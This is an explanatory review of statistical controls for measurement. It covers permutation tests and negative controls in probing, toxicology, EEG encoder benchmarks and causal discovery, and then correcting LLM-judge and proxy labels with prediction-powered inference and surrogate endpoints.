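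Chemists who predict a molecule's activity from its structure have long refitted their models to scrambled activity values, and Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied permutation tests for classifiers in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019) brought the idea to probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal activations to find out what information they contain. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains that a probe's accuracy depends on both what the activations contain and what the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use randomised labels to measure the second part.

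### Rerunning every step that used the labels

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. On the pure-noise dataset that Baygin and colleagues built, a model appeared 93.3% accurate because the analyst had picked its features using all the labels. If the analyst shuffled the labels but kept those features, accuracy would fall to about 50%, and the 93.3% would look like a real finding. If the analyst picked new features after every shuffle, accuracy would still be about 93%, which would expose the fault.

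Corrections also need to be re-estimated after each shuffle. Braun tried to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training, using a probe trained to separate benchmark items from similar items that the model should not have seen. Because the two sets also differ as texts, Braun estimated how much of the separation came from those differences and subtracted it. The permutation test shuffled the labels and refitted the probe but kept the original correction.

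When Braun re-estimated the correction on other random splits of the same data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. If the two sources of variation are independent, the true spread is about 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the one the test used. The only significant result in the paper had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the extra variation. Braun had tested the protocol on simulated data without finding the problem, because the simulated correction was much more precise than the real one.

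### Choosing which use of the labels to break

An analysis may use the target labels for several purposes, and a control tests only the use it disrupts. Mansouri and Arai used SR-p53 labels both to choose extra assays for Tox21 and to build certificates. Their seven-assay rule had decided only 0.66% of held-out compounds without running SR-p53. To raise that share, they let a program add one or two of four other stress-response assays. In each of 200 random splits, the program used the calibration compounds to pick the assay that placed the most compounds in groups of at least 50 that all had the same SR-p53 label.

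The program chose SR-MMP, which detects damage to a cell's mitochondria, and then SR-HSE, which detects a response to damaged proteins. The rule decided 5.64% of held-out compounds with the first assay and 6.58% with both. Choosing an assay at random, by its uncertainty, or by its similarity to the benchmark gave lower shares.

In the control, Mansouri and Arai shuffled the calibration labels only while the program was choosing. They then built the certificates from the real labels and scored the held-out compounds as before. They report that the shuffling reduced the gain, but not by how much. This omission is serious because any added assay splits the groups differently and might raise the decided share somewhat, so a reader can't tell whether choosing by SR-p53 labels produced most of the rise or a small part of it.

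The design itself is sensible because it does more than compare the program with random choice. If about 1.4% of the compounds are active, as the earlier results imply, a group of 50 has a roughly even chance of containing no active compounds. A program working from shuffled labels would therefore tend to favour assays that split off groups just above the minimum size. The control includes this chance advantage of small groups, so the gain that disappears under shuffling should come from a real connection between the chosen assays and SR-p53.

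But the control cannot test the certificates, because Mansouri and Arai built them from real labels in both versions. To test them, a team would keep the chosen assays and shuffle the calibration labels before building the certificates. Any unanimous group would then be unanimous by chance, and the team could compare the error rates of the shuffled-label and real certificates on real held-out labels. The comparison would be worth making for Tox21, where the seven-assay certificates did no better than passing compounds at random. Mansouri and Arai give no error rate for the decisions made with the extra assays.

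### Shuffling within people, sites and periods

A shuffle is a fair comparison only if every shuffled arrangement would have been as likely as the real one had there been no link. This means the labels must be exchangeable, as the calibration cases must be in conformal prediction. Exchangeability often fails when several records come from the same person, place or period.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) includes the task of distinguishing 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy people using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings were cut into 13,170 four-second segments. All of a person's segments have the same diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among the people and gave each person's segments the same new label. With the shuffled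 labels, the AUCs averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073.

If Zare had shuffled the segments one by one, the standard deviation of the shuffled AUCs would have been only about 0.005. An AUC of 0.55 would then have seemed ten standard deviations above chance, even though luck alone can easily produce that score with 65 people.

Restricting the shuffle also reduces the number of possible arrangements. Suppose all patients in a hospital share one label, and two of a team's five hospitals are positive. There are only ten ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1, even if each hospital supplies thousands of patients.

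Related test questions also need to be relabelled together. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained probes to tell whether a piece of evidence bears on a particular causal question. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade mathematics can support a comparison of schools' sixth-grade results but have no bearing on ninth-grade results. The 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios, and prompts from the same scenario resemble each other. So in each of 1,000 shuffles, they drew one relabelling per scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts and refitted the probe. In the one test that tuned a probe setting on the training data, they also repeated the tuning in every shuffle.

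Data collected over time pose a harder problem, because a complete shuffle destroys the patterns that both events and outcomes follow. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. They recorded 71 kinds of corporate action, such as completing an acquisition, and 11 items from the companies' accounts, such as revenue. Annotators who had not seen the data labelled 222 action-item pairs "direct", meaning that they judged the action to change the item directly, and 429 "not direct".

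Jonnalagedda and colleagues then scored each pair by comparing how the item changed over the next four quarters in companies that took the action and in companies that did not. For items paired with the same action, a direct item scored higher than a not-direct one with probability 0.658, which is the AUC. They compared this AUC with those from eight kinds of shuffle, each run 400 times. The table shows how four of the shuffles differ.

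| What the shuffle does | Average shuffled AUC | Real AUC minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the "direct" and "not direct" labels within each action | 0.501 | 0.157 |
| Gives each company's whole history of actions to another company | 0.501 | 0.157 |
| Moves each company's action dates by at least five quarters | 0.538 | 0.120 |
| Moves the dates by any distance | Up to 0.556 | 0.102 |

None of the shuffles reached 0.658, so p is at its minimum of 1/401 (0.0025) for every kind of shuffle. The averages differ because the date shifts preserve which companies took each action. Those companies differ from the rest more on some items than on others, and the direct labels are concentrated on particular items. The direct pairs therefore tend to score higher even with the wrong dates. A team that only swapped labels would attribute the whole difference to the timing of the actions, when part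 of it reflects the kind of company that takes them.

Moving the dates too little causes the opposite error. The score covers four quarters after each action, so a one-quarter shift leaves most of the real effect inside that window. The AUC stays between 0.627 and 0.675, and a team that used such shifts as its comparison would wrongly conclude that it had found nothing. With shifts of five to eight quarters, the AUC falls to between 0.480 and 0.507, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues use shifts of at least five quarters as their main comparison.

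Ranking methods by their advantage over their own shuffled results, instead of by AUC alone, can change which one looks best. Longitudinal LiNGAM, an established method for finding causes in repeated measurements, reached an AUC of 0.700, higher than the simple comparison's 0.658 on the same data. But it also reached 0.643 when Jonnalagedda and colleagues moved the dates. Its advantage over its shuffled result was therefore 0.057, about half of the simple comparison's 0.120.

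### The EEG protocol

Zare's study shows how much can remain uncertain after a permutation test succeeds. It examines five encoders, neural networks that convert a stretch of EEG into a list of numbers. Their developers trained them on large collections of recordings, hoping they would learn patterns useful for many medical tasks. Zare left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output.

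The protocol combines four controls:

- Zare compared the encoders with simple features calculated by standard formulas, such as the strength of the signal in each frequency band.
- Zare replaced an encoder's trained weights with random numbers and trained the classifier again.
- Zare shuffled the labels.
- For one encoder that Zare also adapted to a task with further training, the control was to repeat that training with scrambled labels.

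The table gives AUCs for the two encoders that received the most controls. REVE's training data came from about 25,000 people.

| Task | Encoder | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Random weights | Best simple features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
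| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | Other analysis | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | Not run | 0.667 | 0.734 |

The seizure recordings come from 23 children with epilepsy. For each child, Zare trained the classifier on the other 22 and tested it on that child's segments, a quarter of which contained a seizure. Because each child has segments with and without seizures, Zare shuffled the labels within each child. None of the 100 shuffles reached 0.793, the score with the true labels, so p is 0.0099. That score is 29 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Seizure segments follow one another in time and resemble each other, so a shuffle that kept them together would give a wider spread of scores. The spread would have to be about fifteen times as wide to put the result in doubt.

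REVE also did better with its trained weights than with random ones, so its training helped. Its advantage over simple features is less certain. Zare estimates it at 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2. The estimate favours REVE, but a sample of 23 children is too small to settle the question. Zare also chose the comparison model after seeing results, and the stored data had lost the signal's absolute strength, which simple features might have used to recognise seizures.

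BIOT's p-value for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people is also 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles allow. But the trained network scored 0.836, the same network with random weights scored 0.835, and the simple features did about as well. The diagnoses are clearly related to the recordings, but there is no sign that training helped BIOT detect the relationship. Zare tried only one set of random weights here, and the interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 6.0 points, so a modest benefit from training remains possible.

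A network with random weights can do this well because its output still keeps some of the information in the signal, which the classifier can learn to use. The network's architecture also matters. On the seizure task, REVE with random weights scored 0.691, while random combinations of the signal scored 0.505.

**Two kinds of dementia.** A permutation test can give different results for different versions of an analysis. For BIOT, one of 100 shuffles did as well as the real labels, giving a p-value of 2/101, or 0.0198. Zare tested REVE on one averaged recording per person, where its AUC was 0.670 instead of 0.767. Nine shuffles did as well, giving a p-value of 0.099. Because this test used a different calculation, it doesn't show that the 0.767 was luck, but it offers little evidence that it wasn't. REVE's 9.6-point lead over simple features has an interval from −3.2 to 23.4.

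Zare's hardest test, on dementia, used 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. REVE scored 0.570 with its trained weights and 0.667 with random ones. The gap was between 9.2 and 10.2 points in each of three runs, although the runs reused the same recordings. All five encoders did worse than simple features, which scored 0.734. Zare did not shuffle the labels on this task, so unlike the Alzheimer's task, it is not an example of a model passing a permutation test and failing another control. The result does show that a large pretrained encoder can be worse than an untrained one for a particular use.

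Zare adapted REVE with labels from Western recordings before using it on the Korean recordings, and ran a control with the labels scrambled. REVE scored 0.8397 on a two-way task after training on the correct labels and 0.8392 after training on the scrambled ones. The correct labels seem to have added nothing, but the two versions also had different training schedules, so Zare treats the comparison as descriptive.

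Zare would credit an encoder with an advantage only if it reliably beat the best simple features, had not been trained on the test data or closely related data, and passed the random-weight and permutation controls. No encoder met all these conditions on any task. Zare set the conditions after the analyses, so they are better read as a summary of the weaknesses than as a test that the encoders failed.

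### What a successful shuffle leaves open

Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between them and the evidence, including connections the team does not want. A successful test shows that at least one connection existed, but not which one.

Zare trained classifiers to recognise which of two datasets a recording came from. The AUC was 1.000 with each of the five encoders, and fell to between 0.488 and 0.506 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels. The result held when each dataset contributed 88 recordings, and REVE also separated two Western datasets perfectly. Filtering out power-line hum and equalising signal strength reduced REVE's AUC only to 0.999.

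Suppose a company collected its dementia recordings at one hospital and its healthy recordings at another. A classifier could reach an AUC of 1.000 by recognising the hospital, without learning anything about dementia, and it would easily pass a permutation test. Zare's medical tasks avoid this problem because each uses a single dataset. The problem is common in research on whether language models have seen particular texts. Braun cites Das and colleagues, who examined several widely used test sets in which the seen texts were older than the unseen ones. A classifier with no access to the language model could tell the two groups apart by topic and style.

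A permutation test can also miss leaks between training and test data. Some patients in the Korean dataset have several recordings, and the public files do not identify these patients, so a model may be tested on patients it has already seen. Shuffling labels across individual recordings would give the same patient's recordings different labels, so the shuffled score would fall to chance and the real score would look valid despite the leak. Zare therefore repeated the comparison on 172 test recordings without known overlap. Simple features still scored higher than REVE (0.717 versus 0.565).

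Prior exposure is just as invisible. BIOT had the highest seizure score, 0.875, but its developers had trained it on that same dataset.

A real connection may still be too weak or too general to support the decision. Jonnalagedda and colleagues looked at actions that the annotators had not linked directly to any item. For the median such action, 27% of the pairs still showed a significant change, compared with 8% after the researchers moved the dates. Those changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but by the annotators' judgement they are not direct effects.

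The seizure score has a similar limit. A detector with an AUC of 0.793 might, at one threshold, catch 72% of seizure segments and wrongly flag 28% of the others. One segment in four contains a seizure in Zare's data. If the rate for a patient at home were one in 100, the detector would correctly flag 72 of every 10,000 segments, which cover about 11 hours, and raise about 2,800 false alarms. Few people would wear a device with that many false alarms, even though the detector would still pass the permutation test.

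### Controls that cover the gaps

Random weights and strong simple features show whether a complex model earns its place. Other controls look for a shortcut directly.

A team can remove the part of the input that should matter and check how the score changes. Kong and Li's prompts contained evidence and a causal question. They arranged their 49 test pairs so that both prompts in a pair had the same evidence but needed different answers. A probe on one model got both answers right in 21 pairs, but in no pairs when they removed either the evidence or the question. Classifiers that used only the text, without the model's internal state, got both answers right in at most four pairs.

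An even simpler control uses no input data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored each pair by how often the annotators had called the same item "direct" for other actions. This reached an AUC of 0.860, far above the 0.658 from the companies' accounts and above every causal method they tried. A model trained on these labels could therefore score well just by learning which items tend to be direct. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing pairs only with others on the same item, the AUC from the accounts fell to 0.564.

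They also measured changes before the action, when it could not yet have had an effect. This placebo period gave an AUC of 0.568, compared with 0.540 for shifted dates (p = 0.15). The companies may have differed slightly beforehand, but by much less than they did afterwards.

A team can test a method that chooses among measurements by adding a decoy that only repeats the benchmark, as Mansouri and Arai did with a noisy copy of formation energy. If the method prefers the decoy, it is selecting for agreement with the benchmark, which is the wrong criterion.

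### Testing for an unwanted quantity

Sometimes a team knows which shortcut to worry about. A questionnaire for depression might mainly detect anxiety, or a model meant to predict success in law school might mainly predict race. Psychologists say that a measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture things it isn't meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of this property for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

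The test needs one or more acceptable proxies for the target and one unwanted quantity. For the law school, Coston uses first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as acceptable proxies.

1. The team uses separate calibration data to convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome, here the three proxies and race.
2. For every applicant, it calculates how far each probability was from what happened. This gives four losses.
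3. It ranks the four losses from smallest to largest and notes the rank of the loss for race.
4. It averages that rank over all applicants.
5. It shuffles the four losses within each applicant many times and calculates p with the formula above.

If the model predicts race as well as it predicts the proxies, the loss for race should have an average rank of about 2.5. A much higher average is evidence that the model predicts the proxies better. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting race or the sample may be too small. Coston requires evidence in the model's favor so that a bad model is unlikely to pass. The test works without observing the target, provided the proxies are closer to it than the unwanted quantity, here race, is.

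Coston trained a model to predict first-year grades from an admissions test and college grades. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with first-year grades and 0.39 with race. A second model, trained to hide information about race, had correlations of 0.16 and 0.10. In Coston's test, the models passed for gender, but neither the original model nor the second passed for race.

The result for race needs caution, because calibration does not remove the effect of how common an outcome is. In this dataset, 93% of applicants are white. A model with no information about race could assign everyone a 93% probability of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25. For a grade above or below the median, the best uninformed guess is 50%, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore usually have a lower loss than grades, so even an uninformative model would fail.

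The opposite error is also possible. If the intended outcome occurs in 95% of cases and the unwanted one in 50%, an uninformative model has losses of 0.20 and 0.69 respectively and would pass. A team could avoid both errors by measuring how much the model's scores reduce each loss below that of the best uninformed guess, and comparing those reductions.

The test also covers only the unwanted quantities that someone listed and recorded. If a team tries several models or several unwanted quantities, Coston applies Holm's correction and asks for the full list in advance. Retraining a model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test. After an inconclusive result, Coston recommends collecting more data and, if that doesn't help, reconsidering the choice of proxy.

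| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and rerun every step | Luck, and selection that used the labels | Confounding, repeated patients, prior exposure, usefulness |
| Shuffle within people, sites or periods | Differences between those groups as the whole explanation | Confounders that vary inside a group |
| Shuffle only while choosing a measurement | A choice that owes nothing to the target labels | Whether the resulting decisions are correct |
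| Use random weights | The network's structure as the whole explanation | Whether simple features do as well |
| Compare with strong simple features | An advantage that exists only over a weak competitor | Whether either model is good enough to act on |
| Remove part of the input, or all of it | A score that comes from the remaining text or the pattern of labels | Shortcuts that need the whole input |
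| Measure before the event | Differences that already existed | Other changes that began at the same time |
| Add a decoy measurement | A preference for repeating the benchmark | The choice among several mediocre measurements |
| Compare with an unwanted quantity | Predicting that quantity as well as the intended one, if base rates are similar | Unwanted quantities that nobody listed |

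## Correcting many proxy labels with a few target labels

A team with many proxy labels and a few target labels can use the target labels to correct the proxy average. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers its own experts would accept. A language-model judge can mark 10,000 answers as pass or fail, but the experts have time for only 200. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the judge's pass rate, which may be biased, with the experts' pass rate, which is imprecise because it comes from so few answers.

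### How the correction works

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. For averages, the method uses a formula survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator.

1. The judge labels all N answers.
2. The company draws n answers at random and has experts label them too.
3. It calculates the average gap between the experts' labels and the judge's on those n answers.
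4. It adds that gap to the judge's average over all N answers.

Let F be the judge's label and Y the experts' label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then

estimate = average of F over N answers + average of (Y − F) over n answers

variance = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

On average, the first term of the estimate equals the judge's pass rate and the second equals the experts' pass rate minus the judge's, so the judge's bias cancels, however large it is. The estimate is less precise when the gap between the judge's and the experts' scores varies more from one answer to the next, so a judge that scored every answer exactly 20 points too high would be as useful after correction as a perfect one.

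The judge passes 80% of the 10,000 answers. These are the results for the 200 that the experts also rated.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 52 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The judge wrongly passes 26% of the answers and wrongly fails 4%, so the average gap is −22 points and the corrected pass rate is 58%. The gap is −1 for 26% of answers, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.22², or 0.2516. The standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.2516/200), or about 3.6 points.

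The experts' 200 labels alone also give an estimate of 58%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding the 10,000 judge labels made the estimate slightly less precise. If the judge had wrongly passed only 4% and wrongly failed 4%, the standard error would have been 2.1 points. Matching that with expert labels alone would take about 570 of them.

The method assumes that the labelled answers come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used their labels to build the judge. If the company had adjusted the prompt until the judge agreed with the experts on these 200 answers, the measured gap would be too small.

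### Giving the judge less weight

A later version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = average of Y over n answers + λ × (average of F over N answers − average of F over n answers)

Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), which here is 0.076/0.16, or 0.475.

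For a pass-or-fail judge, that weight is the difference between the experts' acceptance rates for answers the judge passes and answers it fails. The experts accept 67.5% of the first group and 20% of the second, a difference of 47.5 points. The judge's labels show how far the random sample's mix of answers differs from the full set's. If the sample contained 84% judge-passed answers instead of the full set's 80%, it would probably contain too many good answers, and the formula would lower the estimate by 4 × 0.475, or 1.9 points.

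With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with the expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Here ρ is 0.385, so adding the 10,000 judge labels to the 200 expert labels gives the same precision as 200/(1 − 0.148), or about 235, expert labels alone. This saves the company about 35 expert ratings and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points.

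The company also has to estimate the weight from the same 200 labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this adds more error than the judge's labels remove. If both kinds of label follow a normal distribution, the correlation between them must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the judge to help. With 200 labels that threshold is 0.07, well below the judge's correlation, but with eight labels it is 0.41, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. The formula for pass-or-fail labels is more complicated, so these figures are only a guide.

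Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, the company can split the labels in half, apply the weight chosen on each half to the other half, and average the two estimates. The minimum correlation for normally distributed labels then rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.10 for 200 labels.

### The most a weak judge can save

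Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, no unbiased method can make n target labels worth more than 2n target labels used alone, however many judge labels it uses.

For any judge, with pass-or-fail labels on randomly chosen cases, no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the labels can't be worth more than n/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model passes.

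A count shows why. Suppose a model fails 10 tasks in 100 and the judge is wrong on at least 10. If the judge catches six of the failures and misses four, at least six of its mistakes must be good answers that it failed. At least half of its "fail" verdicts are therefore wrong, and the same is true however many failures it catches. Let f be the true failure rate, g the judge's failure rate, and c the share of tasks that fail by both. Then

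ρ² = (c/g − f)/(1 − f) × (c/f − g)/(1 − g)

Since c/g is at most 1/2, the first factor is at most 1/2 when the correlation is positive. The second factor is at most 1, because the judge can't detect more failures than exist. Requiring AG to be at least 0.5 excludes judges that are usually wrong, whose verdicts would be informative if reversed.

The chatbot example doesn't meet the condition for the factor of two, because the judge agrees with the experts on 70% of answers and the experts pass only 58%. The general limit still applies, and here it is 1.17. High agreement does not guarantee a saving. If a model passes 90% of tasks and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge's labels match the target labels 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but they don't reduce the number of target labels needed.

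Dorner and colleagues calculated by what factor a judge's labels could reduce the number of target labels needed, using 2024-era models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail labels, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the factor also slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

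A judge can reduce the number of target labels needed by more if checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit on this reduction can rise to a factor of eight. A judge with a reference answer might be that accurate, but a company testing the newest model on open-ended work may have no judge that much better than the model.

Later work has not overturned the theorem. Mani and colleagues treat it as an upper limit that assumes the best weight is already known, so a team with few labels can fall short of it. Other researchers drop the theorem's assumption that the cases to label are sampled at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for ranking models that remains valid when earlier human preferences influence which pair people compare next.

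### Reusing a correction on another model

The company may want to compare a second chatbot without paying for another 200 expert ratings. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, seems to allow this, because it uses error rates that supposedly belong to the judge alone. These are its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

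In the example, sensitivity is 108/116, or 93%, and specificity is 32/84, or 38%, which again gives 58%.

Suppose the second chatbot is better, with a true pass rate of 63%, and its mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge fails 50% of its bad answers. The judge passes 77% of its answers overall. If the company corrects that figure with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot, it gets 49%, and the better chatbot looks nine points worse than the first. Dividing by the denominator of 0.31 more than triples any mismatch in the numerator.

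Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference between two models when the true difference was positive. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator, which Fiedler calls J, was 0.09 for one model, Gemma 3 12B, and 0.38 for the other, Qwen 2.5 7B.

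Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, which requires target labels for each one and so removes much of the reduction in labeling. Prediction-powered inference already requires those labels, and in Fiedler's simulations its confidence intervals stayed close to their stated coverage when the judge's error rates differed between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can allow them to vary between kinds of output, but evaluators still have to determine those rates.

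### A correct average can hide wrong decisions

The corrected rate of 58% describes all 10,000 answers together. It could support a decision about the chatbot as a whole, such as whether it meets a minimum pass rate of 50%, but it doesn't identify which answers are bad. If the company publishes all 8,000 answers the judge passes, about 2,600 of them will be bad, a false-decision rate of 32.5% among published answers (95% interval roughly 25% to 40%). The company will also withhold about 400 good answers.

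Subtracting 22 points from the judge's average changes none of these verdicts. Recalibrating a judge's scores has a similar limit, because it keeps the answers in the same order. In *proxymate*, a description of Meta's open-source package for checking and adjusting proxies, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) list poor ranking as a fault that no later adjustment can repair, so a team whose proxy ranks poorly has to retrain or replace it.

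A proxy can also be poor for individuals but good for averages. In one of Meta's applications, a model's predictions of individual customers' payments were too noisy to pass the package's precision checks, but its estimates of how an experiment changed the average were much better. Individual errors matter less in an average if they are unrelated to the change being tested.

### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

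Darmon and colleagues describe two failures that recur in practice. A proxy can look accurate on the labelled cases because those cases don't represent the population. A standard correction fitted to the same cases can then leave the bias in place or make it worse.

Both appeared when Meta tried to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue with too much flagged content and too little harmless content. Meta slightly altered the figures below for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.

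| Estimate | Scam rate |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels, as collected | 31.9% |
| Experts' labels, reweighted to resemble all accounts | 3.0% |
| Proxy labels from a larger human review | 13.9% |
| The same proxy after prediction-powered correction | 10.7% |

The proxy agreed strongly with the experts on the queued accounts, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams. Two classifiers built on language models caught 31.6% and 30.1%. The correction was also misleading because it subtracted the gap between the proxy and the experts on queued accounts, which differed from the gap on ordinary accounts.

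The 3.0% is uncertain too. Reweighting assumes that reviewed and unreviewed accounts with the same recorded features are equally likely to be scams, which is doubtful if people flagged accounts for reasons the data don't include. The weights also varied so much that the 42,000 labels carried far less information than the same number of equally weighted labels would. The package warned about this variation, and Meta rejected all three proxies.

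A small random sample would have helped more than the large queue. Among 200 randomly chosen accounts, about six would be scams if the true rate were 3%, and about 21 if it were 10.7%. Cases don't all need the same chance of being selected, as long as the team sets the chances itself. The chatbot company could have experts rate 100 randomly chosen answers from the 8,000 that passed and 100 from the 2,000 that failed, then count each rated pass 80 times and each rated fail 20 times.

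Even with a random sample, correction adds noise. Darmon and colleagues prove that it reduces the expected squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than the standard error of the measured gap. For the chatbot judge, the bias is 22 points and the standard error is about 3.5, so the correction is clearly worth making. They advise skipping the correction when checks find no bias, but a check using 200 labels with this much noise could easily miss a bias of five points, and an interval based on the judge alone would not account for it.

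### Decisions about treatments and product changes

A regulator approving a drug, or a company launching a feature, needs to know the effect of an action. Accurate labels for individual people aren't enough to determine that effect. In CAST, extra heartbeats were a warning sign in individual patients, yet drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. To check whether an effect on the proxy predicts an effect on the target, a team needs past trials that measured both. Each trial supplies one comparison, however many people took part.

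**Prentice's criterion.** A team can examine the Prentice criterion, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, within a single trial. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, it requires that

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

This is hard to establish, because the team has to show that no difference in outcomes remains between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 4 points, and the remaining difference between patients with equal surrogate values is estimated at zero, with a 95% interval of −3 to +3. The surrogate might capture the whole benefit or only a quarter of it. The comparison is also no longer randomised, since patients who reach a low surrogate value only because of the drug may be sicker than those who reach it without the drug.

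Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues evaluate a surrogate using data from many trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other, and fit a line through the points. They then calculate the trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. For a new trial, they use the line to predict the outcome effect from the surrogate effect. The prediction's margin of error has to include both the scatter of past trials around the line and the noise in the new measurement.

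Darmon and colleagues used this approach on the payment model. The outcome, revenue after unpaid bills, takes more than 60 days to measure, but the model predicts it immediately. Across 22 past experiments with 27 tested versions, the trial-level R² was 0.82 and the slope was 0.98. The predicted and actual effects had the same direction in 23 of the 27 versions. Meta now uses the direction of the predicted effect for go or no-go decisions in about 300 experiments a year, but waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise effect size.

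That is useful evidence, but four disagreements in 27 is about 15%, and at that rate roughly 45 of 300 experiments a year would disagree. Some of these would be harmless cases where the true effect is near zero and noise determines the estimated sign. Even if the 27 versions were independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 66% to 96%. Both effect estimates also come from the same customers, so noise shared within each experiment may have raised the R².

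Darmon and colleagues say that this approach is unreliable with fewer than five past experiments and that the fitted line is usually stable with ten or more. With fewer than about 30, they recommend resampling whole experiments to get a wide enough interval. A team comparing several proxies should choose one using older experiments and score it on later ones, as in a sealed audit.

Susan Athey and colleagues (2019) combined several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome, called the **surrogate index**. Researchers use past data to learn a formula that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

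Suppose past data show that a subscriber's chance of staying for a year rises by 3 percentage points for each extra visit in the first week and by 10 points if they save a favourite. A new design adds 0.5 first-week visits per person and raises the share who save a favourite by 4 points. The predicted effect on retention is 0.5 × 3 + 0.04 × 10, or 1.9 points. This is right only if the design affects retention entirely through those two measures (Prentice's condition applied to a set of surrogates) and their relation to retention hasn't changed. Both assumptions may fail if the extra visits come from annoying reminders.

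Netflix tested the index on 200 experiments with 1,098 versions. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the 63-day results 95% of the time, but that the precision of launch decisions was 79%. About one in five launches the index recommended would therefore have been wrong, judged by the 63-day results. Both figures can be true if most versions are not worth launching and the two measures agree on those.

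### Eighty experiments on two changes

Amudala argues that a proxy can support good launch decisions even when its effects correlate only modestly with the long-term effects, because a launch decision depends only on whether the effect is positive. PROXIMA scores a proxy on how strongly its effects correlate with the long-term effects, how often the two have the same sign, and how often the proxy's effect in a subgroup has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

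In the first test, on advertising data from Criteo, the proxy was early visits and the long-term outcome was conversion, such as a purchase. Effects on the two correlated at only 0.42, but the proxy gave the right direction in all 50 experiments. In the second test, on data from a short-video app, decisions based on early viewing sessions were right in 29 of 30 experiments.

The argument about direction is sound, but these 80 experiments hardly test it, because they cover only two changes and both helped. The 50 advertising experiments are random slices of one trial, with about 280,000 people in each, and all compare the same advertising with no advertising. The 30 video experiments are simulations built from the records of 7,176 users, and all compare personalised recommendations with random ones.

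The proxies favoured launching in all 80 experiments, so a policy of launching everything would have scored the same. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. The proxies were therefore correct only on beneficial changes, and they were wrong on the one harmful change.

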